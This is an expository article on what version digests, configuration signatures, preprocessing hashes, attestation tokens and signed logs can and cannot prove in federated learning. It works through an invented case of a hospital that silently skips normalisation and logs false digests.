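# Provenance Metadata and Configuration Signatures in Collaborative Machine Learning: What They Can Prove

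## How several parties train one model, and why its history is hard to check

Collaborative training means training one machine-learning model with contributions from several parties, such as hospitals, banks, laboratories or mobile phone owners. Its main form is federated learning. In the classic version, each party keeps its data and shares only the changes that local training made to the model. This lets organisations learn from data that the law, a contract or commercial interest stops them from pooling, but it also means that no single party sees the whole process.

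The parties can instead share metadata about the training. A version identifier specifies one exact version of a model, program or dataset. A configuration signature is a digital signature over the agreed training settings, and it shows that the holder of a particular key endorsed exactly those settings. A provenance record collects such metadata to describe how a model version was made, from what and by whom.

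Organisations that keep their data on their own systems still need such a record. *PoCoFL* (2026), a proposal for policy-compliant federated learning, points out that European data-protection law requires organisations to show that they comply with it. In *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research*, Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026) list "unaccountable computation" among the risks that existing software handles badly. How much a provenance record can prove to someone who never sees the data depends on how the training works.

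### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They wanted to train models on what people type and photograph without copying any of it to a data centre. Their method proceeds in rounds directed by an aggregator, the party that combines everyone's work into the shared model.

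*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides a typical training round into five steps. First, the aggregator selects some participants. It then sends them a training program and the current model, which is a long list of numbers called weights. Each participant runs the program on its own data, which adjusts the weights, and returns an update, which is either the new weights or their difference from the old ones. The aggregator combines the updates. Finally, it applies the result to the shared model, and the next round begins.

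The usual way to combine updates is federated averaging, in which a participant counts for more if it holds more data. With *K* participants, where participant *k* holds *n*ₖ of the *n* training examples and ends up with the value *w*ₖ for some weight, the new shared value is

(*n*₁/*n*)·*w*₁ + (*n*₂/*n*)·*w*₂ + … + (*n*ₖ/*n*)·*w*ₖ, summed over all *K* participants.

Suppose three hospitals hold 100, 300 and 600 scans, and local training leaves one weight at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 respectively. The aggregator averages these values in proportion to each hospital's share of the scans, so the weight in the shared model is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44. It does the same for every other weight, and there may be billions of them.

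The aggregator has to trust the counts that participants report. If the third hospital claimed 6,000 scans instead of 600, the average would move to 0.49, close to that hospital's own value, and an aggregator that cannot see the scans could not tell. The starting weights matter too. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random weights, the result was bad. When both models started from the same weights, the average did better than either. So it helps to know whether everyone in a round started from the same version.

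### Institutions, devices and volunteers

When institutions train a model together, there are typically between 2 and 100 participants, according to Avent and colleagues, who call this setting cross-silo. Each participant has a name and a reliable connection, and can take part in every round. The models can be large. Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *From Pilots to Production*, report that three US nuclear weapons laboratories jointly continued training Llama models with up to 70 billion weights, at first on public scientific papers. The laboratories have since used the same arrangement for proprietary data on classified machines.

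Institutions can also sign contracts, which reduces the technical evidence they need. Rieke, Hancox and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Future of Digital Health with Federated Learning* that an enforceable agreement removes most motives for sabotage within a consortium. Larger federations where such an agreement is impractical need authentication, traceable actions and verification instead.

In the cross-device setting, where the participants are phones, the population can reach ten billion. Each round uses between 50 and 5,000 devices, and at least 5% of them drop out before they finish. Training a model takes 500 to 10,000 rounds, and a given phone will probably contribute only once. The aggregator cannot address an individual phone because the system uses no identifiers for them. A provenance record that named every contributor would be nearly impossible to keep, and most phone owners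 would not want one.

Open training admits volunteers whom nobody has vetted. *AuditFL* (Balla and Lalis, 2026) proposes that each volunteer pay a deposit to reserve a place in a round and later claim a refund or a reward. A blockchain holds the deposits and the identifiers of the updates, while the models and the training stay off it. The scheme was tested with up to 200 participants on a standard set of handwritten digits, which is far from the scale of the nuclear laboratories. It still addresses a real gap, because a volunteer who signs no contract can have money to lose. Some designs go further and drop the aggregator, so that participants average their models with those of their neighbours. There is then no single shared model to trace until the copies converge.

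### Why the history is hard to check

Much of the difficulty is deliberate, because federated learning is designed to keep training data out of sight, and people who cannot see the data cannot see what is wrong with it. Rieke and colleagues note that a developer may be unable to look at a case on which their medical model fails. In *Towards an Accountable and Reproducible Federated Learning* (2022), Baracaldo, Anwar and colleagues give the example of one participant's table having age in the first column while another's has weight. Training runs without an error message but produces a wrong, perhaps dangerous, model. *Extending FAIR Principles with Observability for Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2026) describes how a factory can stay connected and keep sending updates while its data grows stale or changes format.

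Each party also sees only its own part of the run. *SoK*, a 2026 survey of verifiable federated learning by Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, calls this partial observability. A participant sees the model it receives and the update it sends, but not the other participants' updates or whether the aggregator used the one it sent. The aggregator sees the updates but not the training behind them, and a participant can make up plausible numbers without training at all. A laboratory that joins a federation also has to decide whether someone else's code is safe to run on its data.

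Daly, Eichner and colleagues, practitioners at Google, acknowledged in *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) that current systems offered little means of verifying the aggregator's work, and that even the participants' work was hard to verify. Google has since rebuilt the system behind its Android keyboard. In the new system, which Daly, Xiao and colleagues describe in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026), phones upload encrypted training data to trusted execution environments, which are hardware-isolated areas of a server's processor. Outsiders can read in a public log which programs may process the data. The data no longer stays on the phone, as it does in classic federated learning, but the server side is far easier to inspect.

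The original design does not keep the updates either. McMahan and colleagues argued that the aggregator has no reason to store an update after applying it. Averaging does not require knowing who sent which update, so they suggested that updates could be sent without identifying metadata, over an anonymising network such as Tor. This helps privacy but leaves an investigator with very little evidence.

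Secure aggregation goes further and hides individual updates from the aggregator even while they are in use, because updates can reveal private data. McMahan and colleagues observed that in a simple language model, the non-zero entries of an update can reveal exactly which words somebody typed. One way to hide updates is masking. In the hospital example, the three weighted contributions are 0.02, 0.12 and 0.30. Suppose the hospitals agree on random numbers that add up to zero, say 5, −8 and 3, and each adds its own number before sending. The aggregator receives 5.02, −7.88 and 3.30, which still add up to 0.44, but it never learns the separate contributions. Real protocols choose the masks so that a masked number reveals nothing about the original, and they cope with participants who drop out. If one hospital sends a harmful update, the aggregator cannot identify it by inspecting the masked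 numbers.

Testing a finished model without checking its history can measure performance but miss what a dishonest party put there on purpose. Rizzini and colleagues cite a theoretical result that an untrusted trainer can plant a backdoor, a hidden way to make the model misbehave, that no efficient test can detect. This is why researchers are interested in evidence gathered during training.

### Digests, signatures, commitments and logs

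Nearly all of that evidence rests on a few cryptographic tools. The most basic is the hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, the digest. The same bytes always give the same digest. With a sound function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. Take a text file that contains only the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", and then a copy with a full stop at the end. The hash function SHA-224 gives these digests, first without and then with the full stop:

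`730e109bd7a8a32b1cb9d9a09aa2325d2430587ddbc0c38bad911525`

`619cba8e8e05826e9b8c519c0a5c68f4fb653e8a3d8aa04bb2c8cd4c`

In an example from Computer Science Wiki, adding one character to the input changes 111 of the digest's 224 bits, about as many as would differ between the digests of two unrelated files. A digest can therefore serve as a fingerprint for a model, a program or a dataset, but it depends only on the bytes. If a hospital saves the same patient table with its columns in another order, the digest is entirely different, and a matching digest is no evidence that the diagnoses in the table are right. The choice of hash function also matters, because an ordinary computer can produce two files with the same MD5 digest in seconds, while nobody has done this for the full SHA-256.

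A digital signature ties a file to a key. The signer generates a linked pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. The signer then computes the signature from the private key and the file's digest. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the file, and the check fails if even one byte has changed. The signer cannot plausibly deny the signature later, unless someone stole the private key. A signer can still sign a false statement, so a valid signature does not show that the file's contents are true.

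A party that wants to fix a fact now and disclose it later, or disclose it only to an auditor, can publish a commitment. A simple way to make one is to attach a long random number to the data and publish the digest of the two together. Without the random number, anyone could guess data such as a patient count by hashing every plausible value and seeing which digest matched. The party later reveals the data and the random number, and the auditor recomputes the digest. If it matches the published one, the party has not changed the data since making the commitment, though it may have committed to the wrong data.

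An append-only log keeps such items in order. In a simple design, each entry includes the digest of the entry before it. Someone can still alter an old entry, but they must then rewrite all the later ones, and a reader who kept the latest digest will notice. An operator could also keep two logs and show them to different readers, so readers need to compare what they see or, as on a blockchain, hold copies themselves. A public log of this kind is called a transparency log. Rizzini and colleagues treat a whole training run as an append-only transcript, which lists for each round the updates received, those the aggregator admitted, the combined result and the new model version, but readers cannot use it to find events that nobody recorded.

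### What accountability asks for

Baracaldo and colleagues at IBM and the German research institute fortiss wanted a definition of accountability that engineers could implement. They define it through claims that are verifiable, undeniable, auditable and tamper-evident. For example, a hospital might log the claim that in round 12 it made one pass over its data with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 0.1.

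The claim is verifiable if it comes with evidence that the hospital carried out the step as specified and that the specification was sound. Checking may mean repeating the step. The claim is undeniable if the hospital explicitly agreed to the specification and cannot later disown the agreement or the claim. It is auditable only if any third party can prove misbehaviour from the evidence, which Baracaldo and colleagues take to involve reproducing the process. It is tamper-evident if an attempt to corrupt the record would very probably be detected.

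Signatures largely prevent a party from denying its claims, and digests and logs largely make tampering evident. Verifying and auditing require much more, since an auditor who holds only a dataset's digest cannot repeat the training on it. Baracaldo and colleagues let each federation decide how much of this to implement. A group of companies may care more about finding faults than about proving which member attacked the model.

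The hospital's claim raises three questions that need different evidence: who made the claim, whether the training happened as described, and whether the resulting model is good. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key made the claim, but not that the training happened as described, because the hospital may have lied or its software may have used settings other than those it logged. Even a hospital that followed every setting may have trained on mislabelled scans. Rizzini and colleagues also separate the integrity of the process from the quality of the model, which ordinary testing can often measure with little effort. Conversely, a model can score well even if its training used the records of patients who never consented.

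People disagree about what evidence accountability requires. Some think signed records are enough, because a party that must sign every step, in a log it cannot rewrite unnoticed, will have to answer for what it said. Supporters of hardware attestation would rather not depend on the party's word. They ask for an attestation token, which is a statement about what software a machine loaded or ran, signed with a hardware-protected key. Those with the strictest standard accept only a check of the computation itself, either by replay (re-running a recorded step to see if it gives the recorded result) or by a mathematical proof that the result is correct.

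## What a provenance record contains

Signed records, hardware attestation and checks of the computation all depend on someone having written down what went into each model version. GovTech Singapore's *Training, Evaluation, and Model Management*, a government guide to federated learning, gives a typical list of what a team should record for each registered model version: the code version, the training configuration, the aggregation strategy, the privacy settings and the participating clients. An invented example shows such a record and how it can be wrong.

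### Three hospitals and a change in round 12

Hospitals A, B and C hold 100, 300 and 600 MRI scans. They train a tumour-segmentation model, which outlines tumours on scans, and agree on 50 rounds of federated averaging.

They also agree to normalise every scan first, because MRI scanners have no common brightness scale. The same tissue can measure 900 on one machine and 300 on another. To normalise a scan, they subtract the scan's average brightness from the brightness of each point, then divide the result by the scan's standard deviation. If the average is 600 and the standard deviation is 150, a point at 900 becomes (900 − 600)/150 = 2.

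From round 12 onwards, hospital B stops doing this, and its training program receives 900 instead of 2. Training carries on without an error message, and B's updates make up 30% of every average. Part of the record might look like this, with each digest cut to its first eight characters:

```
AGREED CONFIGURATION, run tumour-seg-01
starting model           sha256 9b41c7e2
training code            git commit 4f0d92ab
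container image          sha256 c83a10f5
libraries and driver     PyTorch 2.9, GPU driver 580
rounds                   50, one pass over the data in each
learning rate            0.001
aggregation              federated averaging, weighted by scans
privacy                  secure aggregation off, no added noise
preprocessing code       sha256 71d6e0b8
preprocessing settings   sha256 5c1e94a3
signed by                A, B, C, aggregator

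ROUND 12, entry from hospital B
model received           sha256 e20f6b7d
dataset                  B-MRI release 3, 300 scans
preprocessing code       sha256 71d6e0b8
preprocessing settings   sha256 5c1e94a3
prepared data            sha256 3be87f10
update sent              sha256 a6f35d92
signed by                B

ROUND 12, entry from the aggregator
model sent               sha256 e20f6b7d
updates admitted         A 0c97b1e4, B a6f35d92, C f18e6a20
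new model                sha256 62ad3c0f
signed by                aggregator
```

The signatures are valid and B's entry matches the configuration throughout, but the entry is false. The settings file that B's software used in round 12 has normalisation switched off, and the prepared scans changed as well. An accurate entry would have contained the digests d47a08c6 for the settings file and 88c2d95e for the scans. The hospitals use ordinary servers, so the record has no attestation token.

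### Version identifiers

The first few lines of the configuration specify the exact versions of the starting model, the training code, the container image (a file that packages a program with the libraries it needs), the libraries, and the graphics driver. Each round then adds a checkpoint, the model as saved at the end of that round.

People usually refer to such things by names like "v2", but a name can be reused. If a developer fixes a bug and uploads the corrected file under the old name, a hospital that downloaded "v2" before the change and one that downloaded it after will train different models even though their records match. The two files would have different digests. A commit identifier in Git, the usual system for tracking code changes, is a digest of the files and their history. Container images have digests too, along with tags that their owner can reassign to other images. Libraries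 and drivers are mostly identified by version numbers, which are reliable only if the publisher never reuses them.

Nobody can tell from two digests which model is newer, so a useful record includes both a name for people and a digest for checking.

A digest also doesn't show who made the file, which matters most for a starting model that comes from outside the federation. Some publishers sign their models for this reason. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains how customers can download a model from the company's catalogue, such as a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, and check its separate signature file against NVIDIA's public certificate. The company also signs its container images. According to NVIDIA, the signature shows that an image comes from a trusted source and that nobody has tampered with it. This covers only tampering after signing, so the image may still contain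 flaws it had when NVIDIA signed it.

Identifiers can also link a model to its ancestors. If each version's record includes the digest of the version before it, a reader can follow the chain from the finished tumour model back through 50 checkpoints to 9b41c7e2. Suppose hospital C later fine-tunes the finished model on children's scans and records that model's digest as the parent. If someone then discovers the fault at hospital B, anyone with the records can search for every model that descends from 62ad3c0f, the output of round 12, including hospital C's. The last checkpoint without the fault, and so the one to roll back to, is e20f6b7d, from round 11. GovTech Singapore wants a registry to list such rollback targets in advance.

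Some federations have no common rounds. *PDFed* (Balan, Gilbert and Collomosse, 2024) describes one for image-generating models, in which participants train at their own pace, without an aggregator, and coordinate through a public blockchain. A round number would mean little there, so the history has to be traced through the links from one model to the next.

The parent's digest is still a claim by whoever wrote the record. A company that fine-tunes the tumour model can leave the parent out or name a different one, and the weights contain no explicit record of where they came from.

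### The signed configuration

The configuration contains the choices the parties make before training: the type of model, the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data), the aggregation rule and the privacy controls. GovTech Singapore adds others, such as how the aggregator selects clients, how much weight each client gets and what happens when one drops out.

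Who signs the configuration matters as much as what is in it, because the project owner's signature alone would show only what the owner wanted. In the scheme of Baracaldo and colleagues, the log first records the project owner's signed specification. The aggregator and every participant then sign the specifications they used to set up their own systems, so an auditor can compare the copies. If hospital B had loaded and signed a file with a learning rate of 0.01 instead of the specified value, the difference would show before training began.

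The settings that run can differ from the signed ones even if everyone is honest. NVIDIA FLARE, an open-source framework for federated learning, gives each site's own privacy policy precedence over the configuration of a training job. In an example from NVIDIA, a hospital can require that protective noise be added to every update that leaves it. Its updates would then be noisier than those from other sites, even though its signed configuration matched theirs. For an auditor to understand the result, the hospital would also have to log its local policy.

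A mismatch can be trivial, such as the same settings listed in a different order, so the parties need to agree on the file's layout before they sign it.

### Three kinds of preprocessing hash

Hospital B made its mistake in preprocessing, which is also the most ambiguous part of a provenance record because people use "preprocessing hash" for three different things. It can mean a digest of the program that prepares the data, of the settings that the program reads (which in the example include the choice of normalisation), or of the prepared scans themselves.

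A digest of the code alone would not have revealed hospital B's change, because the program stayed the same while a line in the settings file changed. A digest of the settings would have revealed it if B had computed the digest from the file in use. A digest of the prepared data would have changed too, but it would also change if B added one new patient, or if the program cropped each scan at random, as many programs do.

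None of the three digests shows that this code produced this data. Hospital B can hash a program it never runs, or hash one settings file while the program reads another. The digest of the prepared scans fixes their bytes, but nobody can tell from it which program made them. Signing the three digests together in one entry doesn't link them, because B is still making three separate statements. To link them, someone with access to the original scans has to run that program with those settings and check whether the output has the digest 3be87f10. Otherwise, the evidence has to come from the preparation step itself, through attested hardware or a mathematical proof.

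Baracaldo and colleagues make such a rerun possible by having each participant hash its original data and log the digest with the data's source, then prepare the data and log a new digest with the name of the routine. They also accept that participants may need slightly different routines, since hospitals store their scans in different ways. So a difference between A's and B's preprocessing digests does not necessarily indicate a fault. Comparing B's digest in round 12 with the version that the federation approved for B is more informative.

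Checks on the data itself can catch problems that digests miss. *Multi-center End-to-End Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (Süwer, Klemm et al., 2026) presents a framework for hospital research in which each hospital maps its own columns to a shared schema, and the software rejects values that break the schema's rules. A rule that accepted only brightness values between −10 and 10 would have stopped hospital B's scans in round 12, if it ran after the point where normalisation should have happened.

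### Datasets, updates, participants and tokens

A dataset handle is a name or permanent identifier that the hospital holding the data assigns to it, such as "B-MRI release 3". An auditor uses the handle to know which data to ask for. The hospital can add a digest, or a commitment if a digest might reveal information about the data.

Both the participant and the aggregator can keep a record of updates. In the scheme of Baracaldo and colleagues, the aggregator logs the request it sends to each participant, and the participant logs the request it received and the update it returns. The aggregator then logs the updates it used. If hospital B's log contains the hash a6f35d92 and the aggregator's doesn't, either the update was lost or one of them made a false entry. If both logs contain it, the update arrived intact and the aggregator acknowledged using it. Under secure aggregation, the aggregator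 sees only the masked update, so both sides have to hash that version to compare their entries.

The aggregator supplies the participant list and round number in every round, and participants repeat the round number in their own entries. The signature covers this number, so nobody can pass off a participant's entry from round 5 as its entry for round 12. An auditor can also count how often each participant took part over many rounds. Baracaldo and colleagues care about this because a model can become racially biased if the aggregator seldom includes sites whose patients come from certain ethnic groups. They also have the aggregator log rounds that failed because too few participants replied. FL-Net fixes the list at the start of a project, by default once three sites have agreed, and leaves out any site that agrees later.

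An attestation token is the only item that comes from the hardware. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing* describes an older version of FLARE in which each site submits its token when it registers with the server. The server checks the tokens again before it deploys a job, and it passes them to the sites so that each can inspect the others' tokens and decide whether to join. The timing limits what the token can prove. If hospital B had presented one before round 1, it would not show whether a settings file changed in round 12.

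### The items side by side

In the table below, a value matches if it agrees with the value the federation approved, an earlier value from the same party, or the value another party recorded.

| Item | Who produces it, and when | What a match shows | What a mismatch shows | What neither shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting-model digest | Publisher at release; each participant after download | Everyone began from the same file | Another version, or the same weights in another format | Whether the model has a backdoor |
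| Code commit | Developer, on saving a change | The parties name the same source code | Different code, perhaps only a comment | Whether that code ran |
| Container image digest | Builder of the image; each site after download | The sites hold the same packaged software | A rebuilt or altered image | Whether a site ran that image |
| Library and driver versions | Each site's software, at start-up | The sites report the same versions | A possible source of numerical differences | Whether the report is true |
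| Checkpoint digest | Aggregator after each round; participants on receipt | Both sides hold the same model | A transmission fault, or different models sent to different sites | Whether the aggregator combined the updates correctly |
| Configuration signature | Every party, before round 1 | The key holders endorsed the same settings | Different settings, or the same ones in another layout | Which settings ran |
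| Preprocessing-code digest | Participant, ideally every round | The participant holds the approved program | Another version of the program | Whether the program processed the data |
| Preprocessing-settings digest | Participant, ideally every round | The participant holds the approved settings file | Changed settings, or a reformatted file | Whether the program read that file |
| Prepared-data digest | Participant, after preparing the data | The same bytes as before | New patients, new settings or random variation | How the data came about |
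| Dataset handle | Data holder, on registering the dataset | The parties mean the same release | Another release, or a wrong entry | Whether the labels are right or the patients consented |
| Update digest | Participant on sending; aggregator on receipt | The update arrived unchanged | A fault, a substitution or a false entry | Whether training produced the update |
| Participant list and round number | Aggregator, every round; participants in their own entries | Both sides agree on who took part and when | An omitted, late or reused contribution | Whether one organisation uses several names |
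| Attestation token | Site's hardware, at start-up or on request | Genuine hardware measured the expected software | Other software or firmware, perhaps a harmless update | Whether the software received the right data |

### What current software signs

Existing frameworks produce some of these items automatically. Flower, an open-source framework, offers something close to a signature over the whole training program. A developer packs the program into one file, a Flower App Bundle, and publishes it on the Flower Hub website. As Flower's *Sign Hub Apps* explains, a reviewer then downloads the bundle, inspects its contents and signs its digest together with a timestamp. When a run starts, Flower's server sends the bundle to every site.

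Flower (2026), the company behind the framework, gives the example of 100 hospitals training one model. If every hospital reviews the program itself, they do the same work 100 times, and they are only as secure as the most careless review. If one authority reviews it for everyone, they must all trust that authority. Under Flower's scheme, each hospital instead lists the reviewers it trusts, and its computer runs only programs that at least one of them has signed. The feature was still a preview when Flower announced it in May 2026. Unlike the participants' signatures in the three-hospital record, a reviewer's signature shows that an expert approved the bundle, but hospital B may never have signed anything. The bundle's digest also doesn't cover any settings that whoever starts the run passes separately.

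FLARE's signatures mostly concern identity. According to NVIDIA's *Distributed Provisioning*, the project administrator signs each participant's name, organisation, role and certificate, along with the server's address and security mode. This list does not include the training settings. Version 2.8.0 introduced this procedure, in which participants generate their own private keys and never share them. NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.8.0* presents this as reducing the risks of handling keys, but it also makes signatures better evidence. If an administrator had generated hospital B's key, B could later suggest that the administrator had signed in its name.

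FLARE can also sign the installation files so that a site can detect changes to them. NVIDIA's documentation for version 2.7 describes a signature on every installation kit. In the current code, however, FLARE writes the signature file only for installations that use trusted execution environments or homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted numbers, according to the comments in NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.lighter.impl.signature*. Other installations rely on the certificates that the server and the sites show each other when they connect. NVIDIA also notes in the comments that a signature file would stop sites from customising their local configuration.

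NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.lighter.utils* also includes a function that signs every file in a folder and attaches the certificate of the "submitter". The name suggests that NVIDIA wrote it for training jobs. Used that way, it would tie the configuration to the person who submitted the job, but not to the hospitals that ran it.

OpenFL, a framework that Intel started, hashes the configuration without signing it. OpenFL's *fx plan command* describes a "freeze" command that writes the training plan to a new file, puts the plan's digest in the file name and makes the file read-only. Participants can compare file names to check that they have the same plan. But anyone who controls the computer can remove the write protection, edit the plan and rename the file to match the new digest, so freezing mainly prevents accidental changes. OpenFL does use certificates to secure connections between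 the aggregator and the participants, although OpenFL's *Public Key Infrastructure (PKI)* states that users can switch them off on networks they trust.

Süwer and colleagues rated 14 existing frameworks on whether approvals, versions, participating sites and resulting models remain traceable. They judged that six, including Flower, met this requirement fully, while FLARE and OpenFL met it partly. They based these ratings on published descriptions and were presenting a framework of their own. A framework can track a version even if nobody has signed it.

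Little of this would have helped with hospital B. A reviewer's signature covers the normalisation code if it is part of the Flower bundle. But if B prepares its scans beforehand with its own imaging software, the signature doesn't cover that step, and neither does a frozen OpenFL plan or an administrator's signature in FLARE.

### Record formats

A provenance record needs a common format if outsiders are to read it. *Federated Learning RO-Crate Profile* (Chadwick, Freitas and Hernandez, 2025) defines one for federated training. It builds on RO-Crate, a way to package research files with a machine-readable description. Version 0.1 of the profile requires entries for the training process, the tool that ran it and the resulting model. It recommends entries for the datasets and configuration files, and leaves preprocessing optional.

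The minimum aim is to tell a recipient which configuration the federation used, so that they can reproduce it. The profile is sensible for that purpose, but its rules don't call for digests or signatures, and it normally treats the entire training process as one action. The three hospitals could publish a valid package that omits normalisation and has no separate entry for round 12.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, designed its manifests mainly for photographs and video, but they can also describe models and datasets. A manifest contains statements about a file, a digest that binds the statements to that file, and a signature. It can also list earlier files as "ingredients", so a fine-tuned model's manifest can list its base model. Each manifest has a single signer, so the hospitals would need several manifests to record who claimed what in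 each round.

CycloneDX and SPDX are formats for a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. Security teams use these lists to find products that contain a faulty library. CycloneDX added support for machine-learning models in version 1.5 (2023), and SPDX added support for AI models and datasets in version 3.0 (2024). Both can record digests and a component's ancestors, and SPDX has fields for hyperparameters and data preprocessing. A hospital that bought a product containing the tumour model could search the product's bill of materials for the faulty checkpoint. But these formats were developed for software that one organisation assembles and ships, so a federation would have to add its own fields for training rounds and each participant's contributions.

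### A mistake or a false report

Hospital B's false entry could have been accidental. Suppose a technician updates the imaging software before round 12, and nobody notices that the update has restored a default settings file with normalisation off. The logging program copies its preprocessing digests from the agreed configuration without checking the files in use, so it keeps entering 5c1e94a3. It also repeats the old digest of the prepared data instead of recomputing it.

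B's staff might instead have switched normalisation off on purpose, perhaps because it slowed their server, and entered the old digests to avoid questions. The entry and the result of the signature check would be the same in either case, so the record can't show whether the hospital made a mistake or lied.

A logging program that hashed the settings file and the prepared scans in every round would help with the mistake. B's entry for round 12 would then contain d47a08c6 and 88c2d95e, so the other hospitals could see that something had changed, ask B about it and return to the checkpoint from round 11. The training would still have gone wrong, but the record would be accurate. The program would help much less against a lie, because B controls the computer and could alter the program or give it the old files to hash.

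To find out which of these happened, an investigator needs evidence from outside the record, such as the imaging software's update history, signs that someone had edited the logging program, or messages from staff who noticed that B's results had got worse. If anything, a visible mismatch counts in the hospital's favour, since someone who meant to deceive the others would have copied the agreed digest.

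## The case for signed records

Supporters of signed records accept that hospital B can lie, just as a company's bookkeeper can. But the bookkeeper signs the accounts, suppliers keep their own, and an auditor who compares them can find a false invoice years later. This holds businesses accountable even though fraud remains possible.

A federation can copy the arrangement if each party signs its statements, other parties record the same events from their side, and nobody can alter an entry unnoticed. This needs no special hardware, and an ordinary server can sign a digest in well under a millisecond. The partners also don't have to check every entry. Suppose hospital B would save €5,000 in server time by skipping normalisation and falsely reporting that it was done, but would lose €200,000 in penalties and lost projects if exposed. Lying is then profitable on average only if the chance of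 exposure is below 2.5%.

In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends a similar approach for AI models in general. Under what it calls the claimant model, a model's maker signs claims about it, and the recipient decides which signers to trust and then checks the signatures. If a claim turns out to be false, the recipient trusts that signer less in future. CoSAI argues that recipients who set their own rules about whom to trust can react more easily to a security breach.

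### A protocol for signed claims

Baracaldo and colleagues worked out in detail how a federation could do this. Their protocol has a project owner, who might be a consulting firm, the leader of a consortium or a group that represents all the parties. It also has an accountability service, which stores the log, and an auditor from inside or outside the federation. It runs as follows:

1. Every party generates a key pair and gives the public key to the accountability service.
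2. The owner signs and logs the specification, which covers preprocessing, local training, the aggregation rule, the number of rounds and the settings.
3. The aggregator and each participant set up their software, then sign and log the specification they loaded.
4. Each participant logs digests of its data before and after preprocessing, along with the data's source and the routine it used.
5. In each round, the aggregator logs the request it sends to each participant, which normally includes the current model. The participant logs the request it received.
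6. The participant trains the model and logs its training procedure, settings, data digest and update. It then sends the update.
7. The aggregator waits for a set time. If enough participants reply, it combines their updates and logs who replied and which updates it used. Otherwise it logs the failure and stops.
8. After the last round, the aggregator logs any changes it makes to the finished model, such as added noise or a correction for bias.

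The owner also writes rules that software checks against the log. One rule might require every party to have loaded the owner's specification, and another that the privacy setting in use equal the agreed one. A third could check whether all participants took part equally often. The software presents the results in a report called a FactSheet, with a green tick beside each claim that passed and a link to the evidence for it.

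The protocol runs on ordinary machines. Baracaldo and colleagues mention trusted execution environments in a footnote, as an additional way for parties to prove which code they ran. They argue that without these environments, an auditor can still see whether the aggregator and the participants have different views of the run.

### Which lies the log exposes

Much of the protocol's strength comes from steps 5 to 7, where the sender and the receiver both log the same message, so a party that lies about a message contradicts someone else's signed entry. The table applies this to the three hospitals.

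| Lie | Entries that conflict | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The aggregator drops B's update and claims it never arrived | B's entry for the update it sent; the aggregator's list of updates | Whether the network lost the update |
| The aggregator sends B a different model from the others, but logs the common one | The request the aggregator logged; the request B logged | Who made the false entry |
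| B sends a harmful update and logs a harmless one | The update B logged; the update the aggregator logged | Who made the false entry |
| B denies that it agreed to the settings | B's denial; its signed copy of the specification | Whether someone stole B's key |
| The aggregator averages the updates wrongly | The logged updates; the resulting model | Nothing, if someone still has the updates and recomputes the average |
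| B reports settings it didn't use | None | Whether B told the truth |
| B and the aggregator agree on a false entry | None | Whether either told the truth |

A conflict shows that something went wrong, but it often doesn't show who caused it. The parties can settle most such disputes by signing the messages as well as the log entries. If B signs each update before sending it, the aggregator can present the signed update and B cannot deny sending it. If the aggregator returns a signed receipt, B can prove that its update arrived.

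The last two lies in the table survive because no honest party saw the event.

### The prototype with German cities

Baracaldo and colleagues tried a prototype on a task from local government. German cities collect written suggestions from residents and want to route each one quickly. The suggestions may contain private information, and the cities had no legal basis for pooling them, so several cities trained a shared model to sort the texts by category.

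The prototype extended IBM's federated learning software. It stored the signed entries on Hyperledger Fabric, a blockchain that only approved members can join, and evaluated the rules with Evidentia, a logic-programming system. Participants needed only outgoing network connections, so they avoided slow requests to a security department to open their machines to incoming traffic.

The sample entries describe a run with five parties, ten rounds and a learning rate of 0.1. One party attests to 703 training texts and the aggregator to 391 test texts. In round 2, the model's accuracy is 43.7%. One entry has the aggregation rule's name where the data-preparation program's name belongs. This is presumably a mistake in the paper, but a rule comparing entries with the specification would catch such errors.

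The prototype showed that the parts could work together. Baracaldo and colleagues did not measure how much time or storage the logging took, and they did not plant faults to see how many the rules would catch.

### What logging costs

Other systems provide some of the missing cost figures. Gu, Naraparaju and Zhao (2024), in *Enhancing Data Provenance and Model Transparency in Federated Learning Systems*, gave each participant a database that records its model after every pass over the data. The digest *h*ₜ for pass *t* covers the new weights *w*ₜ and the previous digest:

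*h*ₜ = SHA-256(*w*ₜ followed by *h*ₜ₋₁)

Storing the full weights each time roughly doubled the training time of an image model with 11 million weights on two of three datasets. Storing only the digests added about 3%. For a model with 86 million weights, the digests added 4.3% on one of these datasets and 1.8% on the other. Hashing and training in parallel roughly halved these overheads. Training the smaller model on the third dataset, photographs of celebrities, took so little time that the digests added 44%. Gu and colleagues simulated the whole federation on a single machine.

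Each chained digest is called a "hash signature", although it involves no private key. Each participant keeps the chain in its own database, so a dishonest participant could rewrite the whole chain unnoticed unless it had to sign the latest digest and send it to the others after every round.

Lo, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Blockchain-based Trustworthy Federated Learning Architecture*, put the digests on a shared blockchain instead. Three participants trained a model to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Over 100 trials, one participant took 2.3 seconds on average to write an entry, and three took 3.4 seconds when they wrote at the same time. The slowest entry, made when participants uploaded one after another, took 16 seconds. Most of the writing time was spent waiting, because the blockchain added a new block only every five seconds. Reading an entry took about four milliseconds. With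 ten rounds of three passes each, a participant would make 30 uploads and wait less than two minutes in total.

The "data version" in Lo and colleagues' system, however, is a digest of a timestamp and the dataset's size. If a hospital replaced every X-ray with a different one and the size stayed the same, the entry would not reveal the change, even with the digest on a blockchain.

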